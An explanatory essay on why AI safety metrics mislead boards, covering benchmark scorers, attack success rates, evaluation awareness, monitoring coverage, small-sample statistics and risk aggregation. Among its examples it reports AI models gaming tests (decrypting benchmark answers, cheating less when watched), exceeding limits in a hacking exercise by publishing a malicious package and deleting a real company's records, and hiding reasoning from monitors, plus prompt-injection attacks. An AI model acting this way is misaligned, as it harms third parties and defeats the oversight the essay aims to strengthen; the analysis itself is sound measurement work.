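The rule for scoring answers can matter more than the questions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models on five benchmarks that all draw on the usage policies of major AI providers. Each benchmark has its own scorer, an AI model with instructions, and every set of answers was scored by all five. On one set of questions, the scorers rated 12%, 29%, 35%, 45% and 97% of the same answers unsafe. The harshest counted almost any reply as unsafe, while the mildest counted only replies with specific harmful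 details. Management could therefore report a fall in unsafe answers from 45% to 12% by changing the scorer, without changing the model.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that changing the scorer affected results more than changing the questions, although they treat this as suggestive because they had only 13 models. The safest and least safe models kept their places whatever the method. The models that moved most had been adapted to a specialist field, and one finance model moved across nine places in the ranking. A company that adapts a model to its own business is likely to have one of these. The benchmarks' results agreed reasonably well on fraud and adult content but not on privacy, the example company's main concern.

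Even a sound benchmark covers only the situations in its questions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed test a single exchange, while a customer may coax the agent over 20 messages. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, 27% of which relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning the designers used questions that were easy to get.

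Some test answers also leak onto the internet. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of its skill at finding obscure facts online and decrypted the answers. A score raised this way shows some ingenuity, but not the skill the test was meant to measure.

Developers can also make a benchmark misleadingly hard. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations that OpenAI picked because earlier models had handled them badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It adds that scores in its older system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because it has changed its policies, graders and data. If a board charted one headline figure from each card, the chart would reflect changes in the tests as well as changes in the models.

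### Attack success rates

The customer-service agent's 3% attack success rate came from 500 single attempts. Suppose the testers had instead picked 500 goals, such as "get this customer's address", and tried each goal up to ten times. If every attempt has a 3% chance, the share of goals they reach at least once is

1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup> ≈ 26%.

Both tests use the same agent. A real thief can try ten times, so the 26% figure may be closer to what the directors want to know.

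Researchers have compared success rates that were measured in different ways. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method of getting past a model's safeguards, against 31% for a rival method. The study counted its own method as successful on a goal if any of 392 responses worked, but judged the rival on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each plain request 50 times, with no trick and the model's randomness set high, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests.

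They set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same thing, which means the same kind of goals, the same number of tries and the same definition of success. And the measurements must be accurate, which depends on the judge, the person or AI model that decides whether each attack worked. If *a* is the true success rate, *T* the share of real successes that the judge catches and *F* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then the reported rate will on average be

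T × a + F × (1 − a).

In their example, two systems have the same true rate, 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the first system scores 46% if the judge has a *T* of 76% and an *F* of 16% on it, and the second scores 60% if the judge has a *T* of 90% and an *F* of 30%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case of this kind, in which judges frequently mistook one model's particular way of declining for a harmful answer.

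The formula can make a low true rate look much higher. If 1% of attacks on the agent really succeed, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly counts 2% of the failed attacks as successes, the reported rate is about 2.9%, and two thirds of the apparent successes are mistakes. The managers could then get below the board's 2% limit by fixing the judge. That would be honest, since the new number would be more accurate, but the agent would be no safer.

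Some of the requests used to test an AI system's safety may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of "harmful" requests included questions about how adult websites charge their subscribers. They also judged that only one of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows that the number of attempts matters even when each one rarely succeeds. OpenAI tested the model against *prompt injection*, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If an attacker could make 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 98% against the older model and 19% against Astra. That is a large improvement, but "99.79% resisted" sounds more reassuring than "a one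 in five chance of a successful attack". Real attempts are seldom independent, so the true chances could be lower, because an attack that fails once will often fail again, or higher, because attackers learn from failures.

The same card reports that older models did worse than Astra on a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI says this is expected, because its testers designed the attacks to beat those models. Half the attacks came from an attacking system whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation for Astra's good results.

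### Tests before release

Before releasing a model, developers test what it can do and how it behaves when it has freedom to act. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring, but testers can get one by not trying hard. Tests can also be too easy to find a model's limits. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded that the model probably could not automate long research projects fully and reliably, but it relied partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

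In the autumn, METR (2026) reached a similar and similarly uncertain view of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR did the work unpaid, with remote access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. A claim that a model is "below the threshold" for a dangerous ability is a judgement that draws on test scores, so a board should ask who made the judgement and what they had access to.

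Behavioural tests count the runs in which a model does something it shouldn't. OpenAI built one after a 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment. It measures whether a model given an impossible task will go beyond the target its instructions allow. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

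Developers often run safety tests without the filters that protect the finished product, so the results may overstate the product's risk. A model can also do better on some safety tests than on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without those safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, yet it did as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every test of prompt injection. An executive who wanted to reassure the board could truthfully report only the prompt injection results.

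### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, and it can make a model behave differently in tests than it does with customers. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception came partly from evaluation awareness. Anthropic still judged the model safe but called the finding an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic.

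Newer models seem to be better at spotting tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic searched the model's internal activity during automated audits for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so a reader can't tell how far to adjust the other results. Anthropic acknowledged part of this uncertainty in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

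A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days on one artificial task and calls it very tentative. If the pattern held elsewhere, a test that the model recognised as a test would understate cheating almost fivefold.

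The customer-service agent could show the same gap if its test accounts had names like "Test User 7". The simplest protection is to make test conversations look like real ones. The company has 2 million real conversations a month to use as models, within the limits of its customers' privacy.

### When the test environment was real

Evaluation awareness is usually a worry because a model may behave better in tests than outside them. In 2026, Anthropic found the opposite problem when its models did serious damage in the real world while describing it as a test. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and added a fourth in September, when it published a longer assessment of the models' behavior.

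All four incidents happened during hacking exercises from the same outside supplier. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's computer and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.

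Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates, because the software running the exercise is designed to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in normal use. In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning described at least part of its surroundings as fake, which was true in the replica.

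So the same test can overstate the danger of a model that is reckless only in simulations and understate the danger of one that mistakes reality for a simulation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. It withdrew that explanation after it reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, this time with stronger evidence that the target was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it finish the task.

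The assessment also describes a decision that would have looked routine in a board paper. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises designed to teach it to respect limits. The version without them did slightly worse on the safety tests, but the difference was within the variation seen between earlier training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake. A difference too small to distinguish from noise can still be real, particularly when the tests don't cover the situations that matter.

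Counting the incidents was difficult as well. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search left out some runs that also had access, so it missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January and came to light in August. The figure "three incidents in 141,000 runs" therefore described the search accurately but undercounted the incidents. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Partly because of these disclosures, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

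### Production monitoring

Once a system is in use, software or staff can monitor what it does and flag problems. Monitoring covers real customers, so evaluation awareness matters less. But the number of flags depends on both how often the system misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor catches, and leading AI developers have had gaps in their monitoring coverage. If the filter that stops the agent from opening the wrong account triggers half as often this quarter, the agent may be making fewer mistakes or the filter may be missing more of them.

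OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. If each model misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 80 of the older model's cases but only 40 of Astra's, the flags would halve with no change in behaviour. Other results make this extreme case less likely, because Astra also did better on other safety tests and evaded monitors mainly when testers told it to. But the drop in flags is weaker evidence of improvement than it would be if the monitor had caught misbehaviour equally well in both models.

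A well-known example of a reassuring monitoring figure comes from Facebook. From 2018 it published the percentage of removed hate speech that its own systems had found before any user complained. By 2021 this was about 97%, but the figure did not count hate speech that Facebook never removed.

Facebook's engineers had made a different estimate. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2021, citing internal documents, that one team estimated the automated systems were removing posts that accounted for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech. An earlier estimate was 2%. The public and internal figures could both be right. Suppose there are 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 40, of which its systems found 39 before any user reported them. The published share is 97.5%, and 960 posts stay up. If the company then makes it harder for users to complain, and the one post that a user reported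 stays up as well, the published share rises to 100%. The *Journal* reported that Facebook did reduce the number of user complaints about hate speech in 2019, partly by cutting the time reviewers spent on them, and that this made its AI look more successful.

Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, replied that removal was the wrong thing to focus on, because the company also showed probable hate speech to fewer people. He preferred to measure the *prevalence* of hate speech, the share of content views that were of hate speech, which Facebook estimated by having people label a sample. Prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about five views in every 10,000. It is the better measure for a director because it includes posts the AI missed. Facebook could still game it, since the company wrote the definition of hate speech and chose the reviewers, but a manager can't improve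 it by ignoring complaints.

The managers of the customer-service agent could produce a figure like the 97% by reporting the share of known leaks that the company's software caught before a customer complained. Because customers rarely learn of a leak, that share would be close to 100% no matter how many leaks there were.

### Incidents and outcomes

Counts of harm come closest to what directors care about, provided that somebody notices the harm. This is easier for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, because injuries in car crashes are hard to hide and US regulators require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, which Fortune reported that November, found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis measures crashes with an injury, whoever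 was at fault, per mile driven without a driver.

Most objections concern the human drivers in the comparison. Police records miss many minor crashes, so Waymo's method raises the human rate to allow for them. US government researchers have estimated that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, an 82% reduction would shrink to roughly 74%, so Waymo would still have the lower crash rate.

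A stronger objection is that the average human driver is easy to beat. The human figures include drunk drivers, teenagers and old cars without automatic braking, while Waymo's cars are new and well maintained. A sober, experienced driver in a new car would do better than average, but nobody has equally good figures for such drivers. A city that wants fewer injuries can reasonably compare Waymo with its existing traffic, but Waymo's directors need a harder standard if they want to know whether the software is as safe as it could be. Human and Waymo trips also differ in weather, road type and time of day, and Waymo's adjustment for where its cars drive can't remove all of those differences.

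Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so only about three would be expected over Waymo's distance. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, has long argued that companies need far more miles before they can make claims about fatal crashes. Waymo calculated the 82% figure itself, but outsiders can repeat much of the calculation from public crash reports. Nobody outside Facebook could have calculated the 3% to 5% figure from what the company published.

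The invented company could borrow Waymo's approach by comparing the agent with its own call-centre staff, who also sometimes reveal the wrong customer's details. It would have to check the staff's calls as carefully as the agent's, or whichever it checked less would look safer. It should also report the number of leaks beside the rate. If the agent starts answering another 2 million questions a month about opening hours, the leak rate falls from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, but 200 customers a month still have their details exposed.

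### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that staff review 3,000 of the agent's conversations, picked at random, and find no leaks. The board pack reports "zero leaks". If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance that all 3,000 conversations are clean is (1 − p)<sup>3000</sup>. To see how bad the agent could plausibly be, find the rate at which so clean a sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

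(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a test finds no leaks in n conversations, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 conversations without a leak, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 2,000 leaks a month in a system that handles 2 million conversations a month.

This is an upper limit, and the likely figure is lower. But the example company has about 200 leaks a month, and at that rate a sample of 3,000 conversations would show no leaks about 74% of the time, even though the problem is serious. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean conversations.

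The calculation also assumes that the sample is random and that reviewers notice every leak. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 0.2%, or 4,000 leaks a month. If they read only English conversations, as the engineer did, the limit doesn't cover conversations in other languages. A new version of the agent makes the old sample much less informative, because those 3,000 conversations were with the previous version.

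The same rule helps interpret results of zero in system cards. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to break out of its test environment. If that test had 150 runs, as Anthropic's hacking exercise did, a true rate of escape attempts as high as 2% would still be plausible under the same conditions.

A clean record proves very little about the risk of a rare disaster, such as a refinery explosion. By the rule of three, the example company would need 300 years without a major leak to show that it met its board's limit of a 1% chance a year. A large leak early on can show that the risk is much too high, but a shorter record without one can't confirm that the risk is acceptable. The directors therefore have to rely on leading indicators and on an argument about how small leaks could grow into a large one.

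## How can results from many systems be combined without hiding danger?

The invented company runs 40 AI systems, and its directors won't read 40 sets of measurements, so somebody has to combine them into a few figures. The usual methods of doing this can hide a dangerous system even when every measurement is accurate and honestly reported.

### Averages

Suppose the company tests all 40 systems for safe behaviour. Thirty-nine pass 99.9% of their tests, and the customer-service agent passes 90%. The average is

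(39 × 99.9% + 90%) ÷ 40 ≈ 99.65%.

Suppose 39 of a company's 40 AI systems succeed 99.9% of the time, and the other, an agent, succeeds 90% of the time. The agent fails 100 times as often as the others but lowers the average by only a quarter of a percentage point, to 99.65%. If the other 39 systems improve to 99.95%, the agent can slip to 88% and the board will still see an average of 99.65%.

Weighting each system by its traffic would make the busy agent count for more and a system that screens 500 mortgage applications a month count for almost nothing, even though a wrong rejection could mean somebody loses a house. Weighting by possible harm may be better, but it requires somebody to decide how many leaked addresses equal one lost house, and managers who set the weights can set them to produce the average they want.

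Reporting the worst system beside the average is simpler, but the worst score partly reflects luck. Suppose all 40 systems have a true attack success rate of 3%, and testers try 500 attacks on each. The worst system will typically show 23 or 24 successes, nearly 5%, and a different system will probably come last next quarter. Testers can distinguish bad luck from weakness by trying fresh attacks on the worst scorer before the report goes to the board. A weak system will do badly again, while an unlucky one will score closer to 3%.

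Pooling clean results can hide a system that leaks. If reviewers find no leaks in 3,000 conversations from each of 39 systems, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.1% on each system's leak rate. A manager who pools all 117,000 conversations can claim a limit of about 0.0026%. That is a fair limit on the average across the 39 systems, but any one of them could still be leaking in one conversation in 1,000.

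### Changes in the mix of work

Combining the results of a single system can also hide a decline. Suppose the agent handles low-risk requests, such as questions about delivery, and high-risk ones, such as changes to an account.

| Requests | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 100 errors in 100,000 (0.1%) | 800 errors in 400,000 (0.2%) |
| High-risk | 2,000 errors in 100,000 (2%) | 2,500 errors in 100,000 (2.5%) |
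| All | 2,100 errors in 200,000 (1.05%) | 3,300 errors in 500,000 (0.66%) |

The agent got worse at both kinds of work and made 1,200 more errors, yet its overall error rate fell by more than a third, because easy requests now make up most of the total. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

The company can remove the effect of the changed mix by applying this quarter's error rates to last quarter's requests. Half of those were low-risk and half high-risk, so the adjusted rate is 1.35%, up from 1.05%. Demographers make a similar adjustment when comparing death rates in countries with young and old populations. A fixed mix goes out of date, which is another reason to report the number of errors too.

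Showing the two groups separately would have exposed this decline, but the separate rates still depend on who sorts the requests. Suppose that last quarter managers had moved 10,000 of the trickier low-risk requests, with 50 errors among them, into the high-risk group. The low-risk error rate would drop from 0.1% to 0.06%, and the high-risk rate from 2% to 1.9%. Both groups would look safer although the total would still be 2,100 errors, and the move would look cautious. In 1985 the physician Alvan Feinstein and colleagues described the same effect in cancer statistics. Better scans had moved patients with small, hidden spread into a more serious category, which raised survival rates in every category without helping anybody live longer.

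### Systems that fail together

Suppose each of the 40 systems has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. The expected number of failures is 40 × 2%, or 0.8 a year, whether or not the systems have anything in common. But how likely they are to fail together depends on what they share. In the table, the unrelated systems fail independently, while the others all rely on one model and fail only when it does.

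| | 40 unrelated systems | 40 systems on one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 45% | 98% |
| Chance that five or more fail in a year | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance that all 40 fail in a year | Practically zero | 2% |
| Chance of five years with no failures | 2% | 90% |

A *common-cause failure* is a single defect that makes many systems fail at once. Directors who judge by experience will usually prefer a model shared across systems, because it is far more likely to give them five years without an incident, but it is also the only arrangement in which the company could realistically lose everything in one day.

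Real systems fall somewhere in between. Nuclear engineers use a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that come from causes it shares with identical components. If the beta factor for the 40 systems is 10%, the chance that they all fail together is about 0.2% a year, or once in 500 years. That is far higher than the chance for unrelated systems, which has 67 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

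A company's AI systems might share something other than a model, such as a privacy filter, a login service or a page of standard instructions. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines and hospitals that had little else in common. Buying models from several suppliers reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In 2023 the computer scientist Andy Zou and colleagues found that text designed to break the safeguards of openly available models often worked on commercial ones too.

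Past results seldom reveal these links. While the shared model works, the systems make small, unrelated errors, so an analyst might find almost no correlation between them. A list of what each system depends on is more useful than a correlation calculated from years without a major failure.

Shared errors in measurement cause a similar problem. If each system's test result is wrong by about one percentage point at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the average of 40 results is wrong by only about 0.16 points. But if one AI judge scores all 40 tests and is a point too lenient, every pass rate is a point too high, and so is the average. The company-wide average then looks more reliable than the 40 results behind it, but isn't.

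Sharing a model has advantages too, since the company can test one model thoroughly and fix a fault everywhere at once. The board needs to know whether the company could cope if it had to withdraw that model for a week.

### Risks that disappear when managers split them

Banks had a different problem with value at risk, the measure that JPMorgan's office halved by changing its model. At the 95% level, value at risk is the smallest loss that a bank has no more than a 5% chance of exceeding. If a bank makes a loan with a 4% chance of losing $100, the loan's value at risk is zero, because the chance of losing anything is below 5%.

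Now suppose the bank makes two such loans, and the borrowers have nothing to do with each other. The chance that at least one of them defaults is

1 − 0.96<sup>2</sup> = 7.84%.

The chance that at least one of the two loans defaults is above 5%, so the value at risk of the pair is $100, although each loan has a value at risk of zero. If two departments each hold one of the loans and the bank adds up their figures, the total is zero.

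In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues set out four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. One is *subadditivity*, which requires that the combined risk of two holdings never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk lacks this property. If a bank's measure has it, the bank can add up its departments' figures and know that the total is no lower than the measured risk of the whole bank.

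When a board sets a reporting limit for each system, it can miss the combined risk. Suppose the directors ask to hear about any system with more than a 5% chance of a serious leak in a year. If all 40 systems have a 4% chance, nobody reports anything, but the chance of at least one serious leak is about 80% if the leaks are independent. A manager could also avoid reporting a system with an 8% chance by listing it as two systems with a 4% chance each.

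*Expected shortfall* fixes this problem by averaging the losses in the worst 5% of cases. For one loan, the bank loses $100 in 4% of cases and nothing in the other 1%, so the average is $80. For the pair, the average is about $103, less than the $160 total for the two loans measured separately. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank regulators around the world, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its 2016 market risk rules (Rau-Bredow, 2019, *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*).

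Rau-Bredow thinks subadditivity is the wrong requirement, because joining two things can create a danger that neither had alone. In his example, a bank with risky investments merges with a bank that has borrowed heavily from other banks. A large loss on the investments can bring down the merged bank and then its lenders. Without the merger, only the bank with the risky investments would have failed.

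Two AI systems can be more dangerous connected than separate. Say one of the company's systems reads incoming documents and is easy to trick, but has no access to anything valuable. Another, an agent, can open customer accounts but is hard to trick. If engineers connect them, an attacker can hide instructions in a document and reach the accounts through the agent. No formula can derive that risk from separate tests, so somebody has to test the connected pair. And while a gain on one investment can offset a loss on another, good results from the document reader don't reduce the harm to customers if the agent leaks their details.

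### Red, yellow and green

The yellow square in the company's board pack probably comes from a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a colour in each cell. Cox analysed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. Very different risks often share a colour, which he calls *range compression*.

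A matrix can also rank a larger risk below a smaller one. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, scores above 0.5 count as high, and the size of a risk is likelihood times severity. Cells are red where both are high, green where both are low and yellow otherwise. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a likelihood of 0.05 is yellow, and its size is 0.035. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.35 is green, though its size is 0.14, four times as large.

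Both hazards lie on the line

likelihood = 0.75 − severity,

and on that line every yellow hazard is smaller than every green one. Anybody who used the colours to find the bigger risk would do worse than by tossing a coin. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats another of Cox's examples, about fuel leaks, in which a matrix from a US military standard makes this kind of mistake. The researchers behind it are building a replacement that calculates risk from *attack trees*, diagrams of the steps an attacker has to complete.

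Reversals happen when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common, which is the usual pattern because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst harms. The agent, for example, gives rude answers every day but may never expose 10,000 customers at once.

Colour ratings work worst for rare disasters. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 post on the blog Eight to Late, explains Cox's result that if red must always mean a bigger risk than green, no cell in the least likely row can be red. That row includes likelihoods of almost zero, where even a terrible outcome makes a small risk. So a company can show its board a red square for a disaster in that row only if it accepts that some red risks will be smaller than some green ones.

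It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that blood transfusions can carry, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency were negatively correlated (−0.81), as the argument requires, but the matrix still ranked the real infections correctly. The researchers found reversals only when they added invented infections to fill a gap in the data. They did find range compression, with the largest risk in the green band 1,000 times the smallest. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

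The green band included HIV, which the researchers scored as extremely severe and extremely rare among donors. It was rare partly because blood services had worked hard to keep it out of the supply, so its green rating depended on those safeguards continuing to work. A director who sees green can't tell whether a danger is small or is large but controlled by a single safeguard.

Colour ratings are no easier to combine. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard on risk assessment, which says that users cannot decide how many low risks amount to a medium one, and that risks with different kinds of consequences are hard to combine or compare. If the company shows the most common colour among its 40 systems, the summary will hide a single red system. If it shows the worst colour, and each system independently has a 5% chance of turning red in a quarter, the summary will be red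 in 87% of quarters and directors will stop paying attention. They would learn more from a count of each colour, the names of the red systems and the numbers behind their ratings.

### Working down from a limit

Campos and colleagues would instead have the company first state the total risk it will accept, then work out what each system has to achieve. They call this tolerance a risk "budget", which developers can divide among different capabilities.

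The company-wide limit needs to be divided among the systems because separate limits add up. If the board allowed each of the 40 systems a 1% chance a year of a major leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33% if the systems failed independently. To keep the company's total at 1%, the 40 shares have to add up to 1%, which is 0.025% each if they are equal. This works even if the failures are related, because the chance of at least one failure can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. It does not limit how many systems fail together, so the board needs a separate limit for that.

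The scheme then turns each share of the budget into a pair of thresholds, one for a key risk indicator and one for a key control indicator. In Campos and colleagues' invented example, a model that reaches 60% on the Cybench hacking tasks must have security at level 3 on a published scale, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. If the company can't meet the control threshold, it has to stop development until it can.

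The board's limit for the customer-service agent, a 1% chance a year of exposing more than 10,000 customers, starts to matter once the risk indicator, the number of accounts the agent can open without human approval, passes 10,000. Suppose criminals make ten serious attempts a year, 2% of them take control of the agent, and the monitoring software misses 5% of those until it is too late. The yearly risk is about

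10 × 2% × 5% = 1%,

which is just within the limit. So once the agent can open more than 10,000 accounts, its attack success rate must stay at or below 2% and the monitor must catch at least 95% of successful attacks. A director can follow this from the company's limit down to two numbers that staff can measure this month, and no average comes between them.

Campos and colleagues favor a control indicator partly because it can sum up several safeguards in a single number. Here that number is 2% × 5%, so one serious attempt in 1,000 gets past both safeguards. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the agent and the monitor run on the same model, an attack that fools one may well fool the other. If the monitor misses half of the attacks that get past the agent, the yearly risk is 10%, even though the attack success rate hasn't changed.

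The weakest part is the *risk model*, the account of how harm would come about, which here assumes ten serious attempts a year. If there are 50, the monitor has to catch 99%. Nobody knows which number is right, and a manager who wants looser controls only has to argue for ten. Campos and colleagues suggest having panels of experts estimate such numbers, guided by measurements. The scheme moves much of the opportunity for gaming from the reported figures to the assumptions. That is some improvement, since assumptions change less often and the company can write them down for an outsider to challenge.

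Developers have not yet done much of this. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. They found that such policies often don't explain why a threshold is set where it is or what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. They want developers to explain their methods for combining results from different kinds of test. Campos co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support for his scheme.

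Campos and colleagues suggest that a company keep a *risk register*, a list of its risks, their owners and the plans for dealing with them. For each risk, the register records the riskiest model's risk level before and after safeguards, so a safe model can't offset a dangerous one in an average.

### What banks found when they tried

Combining figures properly also requires compatible records, which large banks have struggled to produce for more than a decade. The financial crisis that began in 2007 exposed computer systems that could not give banks a full view of their own risks. In January 2013 the Basel Committee responded with 14 principles, known as BCBS 239. Eleven apply to the largest banks and cover qualities such as accuracy, completeness, speed and the ability to answer unexpected questions. The other three apply to the banks' supervisors. The banks had three years to comply (Kutler,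 2026, *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*).

Large banks have been slow to improve how they combine risk data. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) gives supervisors' ratings of 31 of the world's largest banks in 2022. Two banks complied fully with all the principles, up from none in the previous assessment, but no principle was fully met by every bank. Kutler cites a calculation by the accountancy firm PwC that the average rating, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. That average hides one bank's fall to the lowest rating for governance, and average scores for the speed and accuracy of reports went down. Supervisors may have found more faults partly because some had begun to inspect more closely.

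The committee blames old, disconnected computer systems and work that staff still do by hand. It also blames boards and senior managers who gave the projects too little money and attention. Supervisors relied mostly on follow-up letters and very rarely restricted a bank's business or raised its capital requirement.

Banks also tended to rate themselves higher than their supervisors did. Some considered themselves fully compliant while still running multi-year programmes to repair serious faults in their data. The committee attributes this to the banks' narrow reading of the principles. A board that asks managers whether the company's AI data are reliable should expect similarly generous answers.

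The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) lists two persistent problems that matter for any board. Banks still find it hard to trace a reported figure back to its origin, and some struggle to produce accurate reports at short notice, particularly in a crisis. In Europe, ECB Banking Supervision (2025) has renewed its focus on long-standing weaknesses in banks' risk reports.

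This record shows how hard the work is, but not how much it helps, because the ratings measure a bank's systems and processes, not whether its directors made better decisions. An AI company has some advantages over a global bank, because its 40 systems are newer and many already log what they do. But no supervisor checks that its records fit together, and if teams buy AI tools separately, the company can end up with systems as disconnected as the banks' within a year or two.

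Some banks run timed *fire drills* in which staff assemble risk figures for an imaginary emergency. An AI company could copy this with little effort. It could announce without warning, as a drill, that its main model has a serious flaw, then time how long staff take to list every system that uses the model and how many customers each one served that week. If they need a month, the board knows that its figures for shared risk are guesses.

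### What should travel with each figure

The directors saw the agent's leak rate as a colour because each person who handled it removed some information. Five pieces of information would have preserved the rate's meaning, and each needs its own rule for combining it with results from other systems. In this version of the example, reviewers have also sorted the ten leaks by subject and listed which systems share a model.

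| Information | The agent's entry | How to merge it with other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Six of the ten leaks came from 6,000 conversations about new accounts, a rate of one in 1,000 | Keep the worst reading and the system's name |
| Coverage | Reviewers read 100,000 of 2 million conversations, all in English | Add up what reviewers examined and name the systems that nobody tested |
| Uncertainty | About 200 leaks a month, but the true figure could be anywhere from 100 to 370 | Let random errors cancel, but state shared errors separately |
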